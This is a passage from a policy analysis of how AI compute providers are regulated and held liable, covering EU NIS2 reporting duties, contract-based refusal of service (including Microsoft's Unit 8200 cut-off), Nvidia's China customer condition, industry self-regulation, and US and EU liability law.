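The EU regulates providers directly. Its NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure, which covers cloud and data-centre services. It generally applies to firms with at least 50 employees, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. A neocloud with twelve employees and 1,000 H100s would probably be covered, since the chips alone are worth about $30 million and could earn $17.5 million a year if each rented for $2 an hour.

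Article 21 requires measures proportionate to the risk, including access control, backups, encryption, supply-chain security and ways to test whether the measures work. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures, and can be liable if the firm fails to comply.

Under Article 23, a firm has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. If the neocloud discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder had copied a customer's model, the first two reports would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and Thursday. The European Commission's 2024 rules for cloud companies treat a suspected malicious breach of confidential data as significant, so this theft should count. The firm also has to inform affected customers where appropriate.

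These deadlines start when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. NIS2 also does not require a provider to publish every flaw it repairs. It would address the lack of openness that Brackett criticises, but only when something has gone wrong.

For larger firms, which NIS2 calls "essential", the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller "important" firms, the equivalent figures are €7 million and 1.4%. A neocloud with a turnover of €15 million could therefore be fined nearly half its annual revenue. But authorities normally need some sign of a violation before they examine important firms, whereas they can inspect essential firms at any time. So the small, new providers that are least likely to have mature security receive the least routine inspection.

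Governments have also been slow to apply the directive. They had to put it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully done so. These delays matter more for cloud companies than for most firms because a cloud company generally answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment. If that country is late, enforcement against the company can be weak throughout the EU. In March 2026, Brackett still described Europe's new cybersecurity laws as untested.

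### Whether legal standards go out of date

A common objection to security laws is that attackers change their methods faster than legislatures change their rules. The Diffusion Rule gives this objection some support. It required companies to follow recommendations linked to version 1.0 of a government list of security goals, so they would have had to keep following that version until BIS amended the rule. AI may make the problem worse. Brackett cites a project in which Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and built partial exploits for them.

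The law can require a result and have somebody check it, rather than prescribe particular products or methods. NIS2 requires firms to take account of the "state of the art", so the required standard should rise as defences improve. The Diffusion Rule's limit on output would also have applied to a new kind of network without amendment.

Requirements of this kind are harder to enforce because a provider can always argue that its security was appropriate. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of good security, since the provider may have been lucky or failed to notice. A regulator could get better evidence by placing a dummy model next to the real ones and having an approved team try to steal it. This test is better at exposing weak providers than at showing that others are safe, because even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

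Some fixed rules should make as much sense in ten years as they do now, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting a theft and a ban on letting unauthorised people into the server room.

### What to leave to customers and what to require

Under the *benefit* test, this practice has two parts. Providers and their customers gain directly from guards, backups, reliable machines and separation between customers, so contracts and certification can supply most of these protections. A law that repeated the entire AI Controls Matrix would add paperwork for providers that already meet it.

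Market pressure is much less likely to make providers disclose problems. A provider that reports a theft or a serious flaw may lose customers to one that keeps quiet, so all providers need the same duty to report. The United States should adopt NIS2's reporting deadlines for AI compute providers and add a duty to disclose serious flaws after repairing them. In 2022, Congress ordered a reporting system for incidents in critical infrastructure, but by March 2026 officials had postponed the final rule until May. Outsiders can check compliance imperfectly by comparing a provider's reports with what researchers, customers and former employees say.

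Protection against well-resourced thieves also needs a mandate, because much of the harm from a theft falls on the public. That harm would be difficult to trace, because a victim would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model and then find out which of ten sites had lost it. And a developer can switch to a cheaper site that meets its own commercial needs but leaves the public exposed.

The mandate can be narrow. It should require an annual test, in which independent experts try to steal the weights, at every site that stores the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer should have to tell the provider when a model qualifies. A site with 20,000 H100s earns about $350 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, so a $1 million test would cost about 0.3% of its revenue. For a small site that holds one copy, the cost would give the developer a good reason to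 store its weights elsewhere.

Domestic law alone can't secure data centres in other countries. BIS could require the same test as a condition of licences for chips going to those data centres, and accept a European audit where a European regulator already demands one.

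## Provider policies, supplier contracts and refusal of service

A compute provider can refuse a customer even when no law requires it to. It does this mainly through its contract, which lets it end service to customers who break its rules. A chip maker can put similar pressure on the provider by selling only to companies that accept its conditions.

### How a contract binds the customer

A customer that rents chips agrees to the provider's terms, which usually include an acceptable-use policy that lists what the customer may not do with the service. Breaking the policy is a breach of contract, so the provider can enforce it without having to prove a crime.

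Microsoft's customers must follow its Acceptable Use Policy and a code of conduct for its AI services. According to Microsoft (2025), these require human oversight and access controls, and forbid any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in a way that the law prohibits. Read literally, the ban on harm would cover much of what any army does, so Microsoft has a lot of discretion in interpreting it.

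A neocloud that rents out bare machines has to write rules that cover whatever software the customer installs, which it normally can't see. Microsoft, by contrast, can attach rules to a translation service that it runs itself.

An audit clause would let the neocloud demand an explanation, or send in an independent auditor, when the customer with 1,000 H100s uses them in a way that doesn't match the stated purpose. Without one, the neocloud can examine only its own records. A large developer will probably resist such a clause because it wants to keep its work confidential. The neocloud also needs a resale clause that requires resellers to pass on the same rules and name the end user on request. Otherwise, a customer it has banned could return through a reseller.

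Enforcement usually begins with a complaint, a police request, an unpaid bill or a news report. The provider compares the allegation with its records and asks the customer to explain. A warning suits a problem that the customer can fix, such as a stolen password. *Suspension* switches off access but leaves the data in place, while *termination* ends the contract and usually leads to deletion. After a suspension, an AI developer can resume a training run from the last saved copy of the model, but it can't recover a deleted model. The provider can also suspend one service and leave the others running, as Microsoft did in 2025.

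### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises Guardian reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The system reportedly captured millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents, Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit.

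In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, according to the agency's story in SecurityWeek. For its first inquiry, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, or that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

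On 6 August, the Guardian published much more specific allegations about the phone calls, after an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

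The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's data, which partly explains the difference between the two inquiries. Telephone-quality sound takes up about 8,000 bytes a second, so 11,500 terabytes could hold roughly 400 million hours of calls. The storage bill would look the same if the space held satellite pictures or ordinary backups. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. The finding in May was therefore weak evidence that the unit had followed the rules.

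Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters did. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used its systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* doesn't discuss his departure, but it commits the company to stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances abroad, and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns. These reforms seem sensible, because an employee who helped set up a system may know its purpose when the billing records don't show it.

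#### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept supplying the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

The cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's article, but the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to *Israel/OPT*, the Guardian's account of the decision (Davies and Abraham, 2025). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. According to Lawfare, Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had backed up the data beforehand. Those officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) also thought the cut-off was unlikely to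 paralyse the unit. They said its efficiency might drop in the short term, since Azure had supplied tools for analysing the data as well as storage.

#### Too little or too much

Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an "important first step" and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. EFF, a digital rights group, urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much. A year after protesters set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters, organisers still wanted the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

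A joint letter published by Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. This is the hardest of the complaints to answer, because Microsoft could have named the types of service without revealing anything about the data, and outsiders can't tell whether the decision was adequate without knowing what it covered.

Other critics thought Microsoft had gone too far. Ynetnews' opinion piece *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel* accused the company of giving in to activists, applying a double standard and damaging trust in its cloud. Ynetnews' analysis *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* warned that other companies might use the precedent to cut ties with Israel.

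Microsoft acted only after the story became public, which gives the first accusation some support. But it enforced an existing rule, and Semafor suggests that employee activism may not have directly caused the decision. Outsiders can't test the charge of a double standard because they don't know how many other customers Microsoft has investigated for surveillance, or with what result. Annual figures on investigations and cut-offs, broken down by type of customer and region, would help settle the question.

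The objection about trust has some force too. The Decoder, again citing Globes, reports that Israeli defence units have moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. If these reports are right, Microsoft lost business to other suppliers by enforcing its terms.

### Nvidia's condition for data-centre operators

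A refusal by Nvidia is harder to get round than a cloud company's, because so few companies make advanced AI chips.

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, Nvidia's sales and regional teams relayed the condition, which applies worldwide but only to new contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says Nvidia introduced the condition during the summer, before the BIS rule on remote access took effect.

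The evidence that Nvidia told partners to reduce their exposure to China is fairly good but second-hand. The Financial Times had five sources, according to the AFP account in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites The Information, a technology news site, as reporting that the instruction is so far non-binding guidance.

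The condition would be severe for some operators if Nvidia enforced it strictly. Suppose a neocloud in Singapore earns $80 million a year from Chinese customers and $20 million from everyone else. To get 51% of its revenue from non-Chinese customers, it would have to cut its Chinese business to about $19 million or increase its other business to about $83 million. One Singapore company complained to the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Existing contracts don't have to change, so such a company would feel the effect gradually, as it signed new ones.

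Nvidia's condition would also produce different results from export law, which applies to particular data centres. A company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers and meet the condition, although 758 H100s in one data centre can be enough to trigger the remote-access control. A small company that rents ten H100s to each of 30 Chinese start-ups and 100 to other customers would fail the condition, even though the start-ups' combined 300 chips would be well below the BIS threshold and no single start-up would use close to half the site.

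Because the condition is unwritten, operators also have to guess what it means. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue from customers outside China, and AFP as a share of services sold to non-Chinese clients. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would count towards the 51% under the first description but probably not under the second.

#### Whether the condition is voluntary

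No law required Nvidia to choose 51%, so the condition is voluntary in a narrow legal sense, but Nvidia's commercial interests don't explain it well. Nvidia makes money from chips whoever uses them, and TechRadar reports that B300 hardware sold in China in October 2026 for nearly five times its international price, which suggests a lot of unmet demand. Nvidia said in its statement about the report that American policy encourages cloud companies to "win business everywhere they can."

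Pressure from Washington is a more plausible explanation for Nvidia's cooperation, since officials were already examining how Chinese companies got access to American chips through foreign data centres. If so, Ayres and Braithwaite's theory suggests that the cooperation may last only as long as the threat of tougher rules.

The operators have much less choice than Nvidia because they have few good alternatives to its chips. Nvidia has also reportedly cut the number of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year. An operator that hears about "non-binding guidance" from Nvidia may reasonably worry about losing its approval.

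This arrangement is convenient for the government but not very accountable. Nvidia's sales staff can impose a quota over the telephone, whereas BIS would have to publish the text, and Congress and the affected companies could argue about the number. A government that wants a limit on Chinese customers should write it into a rule and take responsibility for it, as BIS did in November, though with rather different limits.

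### Evidence from the chemical industry

Compute providers could also regulate themselves through a shared code. The chemical industry tried this on a large scale after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, and the public saw the chemical industry that way.

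The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but each chose its own targets. For example, the code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the programme did not require outside verification. As of 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

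King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members' pollution fell faster than other companies'. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. A simple total would have been misleading because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They therefore gave each chemical a weight *w* based on how small a spill the government required companies to report:

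$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

Here *e* is the number of pounds emitted. A company had to report a spill of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic once it reached one pound, but a spill of isopropyl alcohol only once it reached 5,000 pounds, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured each facility's performance by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

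They found that companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or had higher emissions for their size and type. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had little to do with the programme.

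The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' improvement, but much weaker reason to think that it slowed them down. The result that members did worse lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. With that control, only companies that joined or left provide evidence of the programme's effect, and there were few of them, since membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Non-members improved faster after 1989 than before, possibly because the programme drew attention to them.

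King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a detailed earlier study had judged very successful. The institute had far fewer firms to manage, those firms competed less, and a powerful regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care later changed. The Duke Chronicle (2002) quotes the industry as replying to the research that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports King's later view that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial checks, often by third parties. He also cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. The 2000 results therefore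 describe a programme without sanctions or outside checks, and shouldn't count against every industry code.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems with self-regulation programmes, all of which could affect a code for compute providers. A careless provider might join to improve its reputation (*adverse selection*), then do less than it promised because nobody checks (*moral hazard*). Others could stay out and still benefit if the code persuaded legislators not to regulate (*free riding*).

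The chemical industry had an advantage over compute providers because its emissions data were public. No comparable data exist on how many large customers a neocloud identified, refused or cut off, so researchers couldn't repeat the study for a compute code. Such a code should therefore require members to publish results as well as adopt policies, and it should let outsiders check them, perhaps with test orders. It also needs a penalty, which would be safer for a regulator to impose because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

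### Who should decide on a cut-off

Of the five tests, switching counts most against relying on refusal to prevent serious harm. Unit 8200 apparently had somewhere else to put its data within days. A provider also has little reason to drop a customer that pays well and harms only third parties. If a government wants to keep a particular customer from using any advanced computing, it has to make that decision itself and bind every provider.

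Providers still need the freedom to refuse in less clear cases, including lawful uses that they find objectionable. The difficulty is that they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a customer *C* a day, a continuing violation costs other people *H* a day, and *p* is the probability that the customer is guilty. Suspending the customer does less harm than waiting if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

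If suspension would cost a neocloud's customer $100,000 a day, and the customer may be attacking hospitals and causing $1.9 million of harm a day, a 5% chance of guilt is enough to justify suspending it during an investigation. If the suspected violation would cause only $25,000 of harm a day, the neocloud should be at least 80% sure before suspending the customer. Termination needs stronger evidence in either case because the customer may not be able to undo it.

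The neocloud may not make this comparison, because most of *C* and *H* falls on other people. Refusing service costs it the rent, which is $48,000 a day for 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour. It may therefore keep a dubious customer with a large contract and drop a small, innocent one that attracts bad publicity.

Some providers compete with their customers, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. If such a provider accused a competing customer of misuse, it could interrupt that customer's most important training run. Even if the provider made the accusation in good faith, the customer would have little reason to trust its judgement.

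Microsoft discussed its decision with the Israeli defence ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. That is better than a cut-off without explanation, but Microsoft was reviewing its own decision. A start-up that depends on one neocloud may have neither the lawyers nor the other suppliers that a defence ministry has.

For customers large enough to need a full identity check, the law should require providers to give written notice of the rule, the suspected breach and the services affected. The customer should be able to reply before termination, and to take the dispute to an independent arbitrator who can read confidential evidence. In an emergency, a provider could suspend service first, but it should have to hear the customer within a few days. If the arbitrator found the suspension unjustified, the customer should at least get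 its rent back. Police may sometimes need the notice delayed. A customer barred by export law should appeal to BIS, because the provider has no discretion to restore service.

An inspector could check most of this from a provider's files. Customers who were wrongly treated could also enforce the procedure themselves, since they know who cut them off and roughly what it cost them.

The right to retrieve data is harder to settle. An AI company that loses its provider should normally be able to take its model elsewhere, because otherwise the provider could destroy its business by closing its account. But if the Guardian's sources are right, being able to move data also let Unit 8200 keep the archive that prompted the complaint. A provider shouldn't decide by itself to confiscate a customer's data. If the data may be evidence of a crime or the means of committing one, the provider should preserve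 a copy and ask a court whether the customer can have the data back.

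## Liability for what customers do with rented compute

A provider that keeps serving a dangerous customer may face lawsuits from the customer's victims as well as action from a regulator. Suppose the neocloud accepts the month-old company's order for 1,000 H100s. In the third week, a security firm warns the neocloud in writing that the account is probing hospital networks, and it warns the neocloud again a week later. A sales manager closes both complaints after seeing that the customer pays on time. In the tenth week, the customer uses the chips to break into 40 hospitals and lock their computers, causing $500 million of harm. The customer then disappears, so the hospitals and their patients sue the neocloud.

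In an American court, they could argue that the neocloud was careless (negligence) or that it knowingly helped the attacker (aiding and abetting).

### Carelessness

A negligence claim needs a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

The duty is probably the hardest of the four to establish. Courts rarely require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, except in some cases, such as when the company has a particular kind of control over the wrongdoer. The hospitals would argue that the neocloud could have stopped the customer by closing one account. Whether that is enough control to create a duty is an open question for compute providers.

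The warnings make breach much easier to prove. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suspending the account for a week would have cost the neocloud $336,000 in rent. Even if the customer had lost twice that amount, the total would have been about $1 million, so the suspension would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 0.2% chance of preventing a $500 million attack.

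To prove causation, the hospitals must show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened if the neocloud had acted. The neocloud would reply that the customer could have rented chips elsewhere within days. This defence is stronger when chips are plentiful, but it creates a problem for the law, because every provider could make the same argument about the others. The neocloud might also argue that the customer's crime was the real cause, but courts are less receptive to this when the crime is the one the neocloud was warned about.

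As for damage, injured patients have a straightforward claim. The hospitals may not, because many courts don't let people who had no prior relationship with the defendant recover purely financial losses in negligence. Much of the $500 million could be lost revenue from cancelled operations, and perhaps no one would have to compensate the hospitals for it.

### Knowing help

The leading modern case on aiding and abetting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

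The Court used a three-part test from an older case. The test requires that someone committed a wrongful act, that the defendant was generally aware of its role in wrongdoing, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the act itself. Courts weigh six factors to decide whether the assistance was substantial.

| Factor | How it applies to the neocloud |
|---|---|
| Nature of the act | A serious attack that relied on a lot of computing power |
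| Amount of help | 1,000 chips, but on ordinary commercial terms |
| Presence at the time | Its machines ran the attack, though no employee took part |
| Relationship with the wrongdoer | A negotiated contract, but no shared aim |
| State of mind | Two specific warnings, but no wish for the attack to succeed |
| Duration | About six weeks after the second warning |

The Court weighs knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that gave little help is liable only if it had a more guilty state of mind. The justices unanimously held that the relatives satisfied the first two parts of the test but failed the third. The platforms had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, and the Court called this relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Nothing connected the platforms to the planning of this attack.

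The Court also said that the relatives had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for crime, but it left open whether such a duty might exist in other situations. It suggested that a supplier could be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group. Its example was a drug distributor that mailed a customer far more morphine than anyone would normally order.

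### Knowledge without intent

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026) went further in protecting providers, at least in copyright law. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that particular connections were being used for music piracy. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. At trial, a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

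The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. Under the majority's rule, a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the piracy and failing to stop it is not enough. This rule seems to reject a standard based on knowledge and material contribution that appeal courts had used for more than 50 years (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

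Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept liability for ordinary aiding and abetting, and noted that courts can sometimes infer intent when someone acts while substantially certain of the consequences. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it.

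### How far the two cases protect a compute provider

Compute is at least as general-purpose as an internet connection, so a court that applied the *Cox* rule to the hospitals' claim would almost certainly reject it. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, where the majority was reluctant to extend liability beyond what Congress had written into the statute. A state court hearing the hospitals' claim doesn't have to follow it. *Taamneh* has wider influence because the Court drew on general principles of tort law, although Justice Jackson warned in a separate opinion that those principles don't necessarily carry over to other contexts.

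The hospitals also have a stronger case on the facts than the earlier claimants had. The neocloud has perhaps a hundred large customers, negotiates with each and knows which account the warnings were about, whereas a social network has billions of users and screens hardly any of them. The link between the service and the harm is much closer too, since the attack ran on the neocloud's own chips.

Even so, the aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail on these facts. The sales manager was indifferent to the warnings, and neither group of justices in *Cox* treated indifference as intent. The claim might succeed if the neocloud had understood the warnings and then given the customer new internet addresses so that hospitals couldn't block it. That would be the kind of special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*.

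A claim is even harder to win if the customer rented the compute through a reseller. Justice Sotomayor compared the regional internet companies that buy capacity from Cox to the middlemen in a 2025 case. In that case, Mexico failed to hold American gun makers liable for sales to drug cartels. The gun makers didn't control the middlemen or know which dealers were supplying the cartels. If the attacker had rented its chips through a reseller, the neocloud could similarly argue that it didn't control the reseller or know which customer was responsible, and the reseller could say that it never saw what the machines were doing.

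Victims of foreign governments now also have less scope to sue technology suppliers under US human rights law. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong movement alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped China persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort Statute* (2026) reports that the Court ruled against them six to three in June 2026. The Court held that judges can't create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreigners had used to sue over human rights abuses, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover aiding and abetting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, stresses that they accused Cisco of building customised software, not of selling a general product.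 Even a provider that designs a cluster for a repressive government therefore faces less risk of liability under these two laws, though the decision doesn't affect ordinary negligence claims.

### The European exemption for hosts

European law also makes a provider's liability depend on what it knows, but gives it less room to ignore warnings. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a host isn't liable for what its customers store if it doesn't know about the illegal activity or content (Article 6, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*). If somebody sues for damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A host that finds out keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access.

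In the hospital case, the two warnings would probably make the neocloud "aware" for the purposes of a damages claim, and it did nothing for six weeks. Even without the exemption, it would be liable only if the hospitals proved a claim under national law.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a cyberattack. The Act's recitals list cloud computing as an example of hosting, but Article 6 concerns "information stored" by a customer. That describes stolen patient records kept on the neocloud's drives, but it is a poor description of the work its chips do in breaking into a hospital. Much of what a compute provider sells may therefore fall outside the exemption, in which case ordinary national law would apply.

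The liability exemption doesn't protect a host whose active role gives it knowledge of the customer's information or control over it, according to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*. A neocloud that only supplies machines looks neutral, but it may not if its engineers help tune the customer's model. A service doesn't lose protection just because it makes its users impossible to identify, so confidential computing shouldn't count against a provider.

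### Rented chips and defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, so chips already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that in mid-2026 member states were at very different stages of putting it into national law.

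The hospitals couldn't recover anything under the directive. A server is a product, but renting access to one is a service, and the directive excludes services as such. The chips also weren't defective, because they carried out the customer's instructions. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

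Providers could still face product liability in a few cases. Software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A hyperscaler could therefore be liable for a defect in chips it designed or in software it supplies. Suppose a flaw in its software lets an attacker escape from one customer's container and disable another customer's medical service, and a patient dies. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and no contract can exclude that liability.

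This makes providers responsible for the safety of their own technology but not for their choice of customers. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, Law360 reports.

### When it pays not to look

If liability depends on knowledge, a provider may be safer knowing less about its customers. Suppose the neocloud has 100 customers like the one in the example, each worth $1.3 million in profit, and two of them are planning attacks. A thorough investigation costs $11,800 per customer, as calculated earlier, so checking all of them would cost about $1.2 million. Dropping the two would cost another $2.6 million in profit. The neocloud would therefore save $3.8 million by not investigating, and it would avoid liability because nobody could show that it knew about the planned attacks.

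Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but this usually requires evidence that the provider already had strong suspicions. A provider that has never set up a complaints desk may never have formed any.

European law has the same weakness. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* notes that the older e-commerce rules impose no general duty on platforms to monitor what they host, and the Digital Services Act keeps this rule. Under the Act, a host doesn't lose its exemption from liability merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. That removes one reason not to look, but whatever the host finds still counts as knowledge, and the host then has to act.

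#### Rewarding the providers that check

A safe harbour could reverse the incentive. A legislature would make a provider liable for harm by any large customer it had failed to check, and protect a provider that had carried out defined checks and acted on the results. If each of the two dangerous customers has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and victims trace one attack in four to the neocloud, not looking now has an expected cost of

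$$2 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \times \$100\ \text{million} = \$5\ \text{million}$$

That is more than the $3.8 million cost of looking. But if victims traced only one attack in six, not looking would cost $3.3 million and would again be cheaper.

A safe harbour is worth little to a company that nobody can sue successfully, so the liability has to come first. American copyright law has protected internet providers since 1998 if they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor complained that the *Cox* decision makes this protection obsolete, since a provider that does nothing is now just as safe. Cox's lawyer conceded that the provision would no longer do anything. The majority replied that Congress had created a defence, not a liability. If Congress wanted compute providers to check their customers in return for protection, it would therefore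 have to write both the liability and the defence into the statute.

The usual objection to a safe harbour is that providers would meet its formal requirements without exercising any judgment. A neocloud could file a customer's certificate of incorporation, record an implausible purpose and still claim protection after an attack. As the earlier comparison of instruments found, full protection also lets the riskiest firms cut their spending to the legal minimum. Cox also had a procedure on paper, with warnings, suspensions and possible termination after 13 notices, but a lower court had already decided that the company didn't qualify for the copyright safe harbour in the period at issue.

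The objection is a good reason to limit the protection. A safe harbour should block claims that a provider ought to have investigated more thoroughly than the law required, but not claims that it ignored a specific warning or what its own checks found. In the hospital case, the safe harbour wouldn't protect the neocloud, even with a perfect customer file, because the company closed both complaints without reading them properly. The regulator should also update the list of checks, so that a provider can't rely on a procedure that attackers learned to evade years ago.

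### A provider that can't pay

Even clear liability has a limited effect on a provider that could not pay for the harm a customer might do. If a provider has assets of $2 billion and a customer could do $10 billion of harm, the provider faces at most a fifth of the loss.

On the assumptions of the earlier security example, a provider that fears losing *h* million dollars spends (√*h* − 1) million dollars on care. This spending isn't proportional to *h*, so the provider doesn't necessarily take a fifth of the ideal care.

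| What the provider fears losing | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $99 million | 1.0% | $199 million |
| $2 billion | $44 million | 2.2% | $267 million |
| $500 million | $21 million | 4.5% | $469 million |

With $2 billion at stake, the provider spends less than half of what it should, and a disaster becomes more than twice as likely. The last row may be more realistic for a company that borrows heavily to buy chips. If it owes $1.5 billion against its $2 billion of assets, its owners have only $500 million to lose. Lenders with a claim on the chips would also be paid before the victims. A company can put even less at stake by placing each data centre in a separate subsidiary with few assets.

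#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. A provider has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover voluntarily, since most of the benefit would go to victims it couldn't otherwise have paid. If the law required the cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, a provider that spent $44 million on care would pay a premium of $224 million. Spending another $55 million on care, for a total of $99 million, would cut the premium by $124 million, to $100 million.

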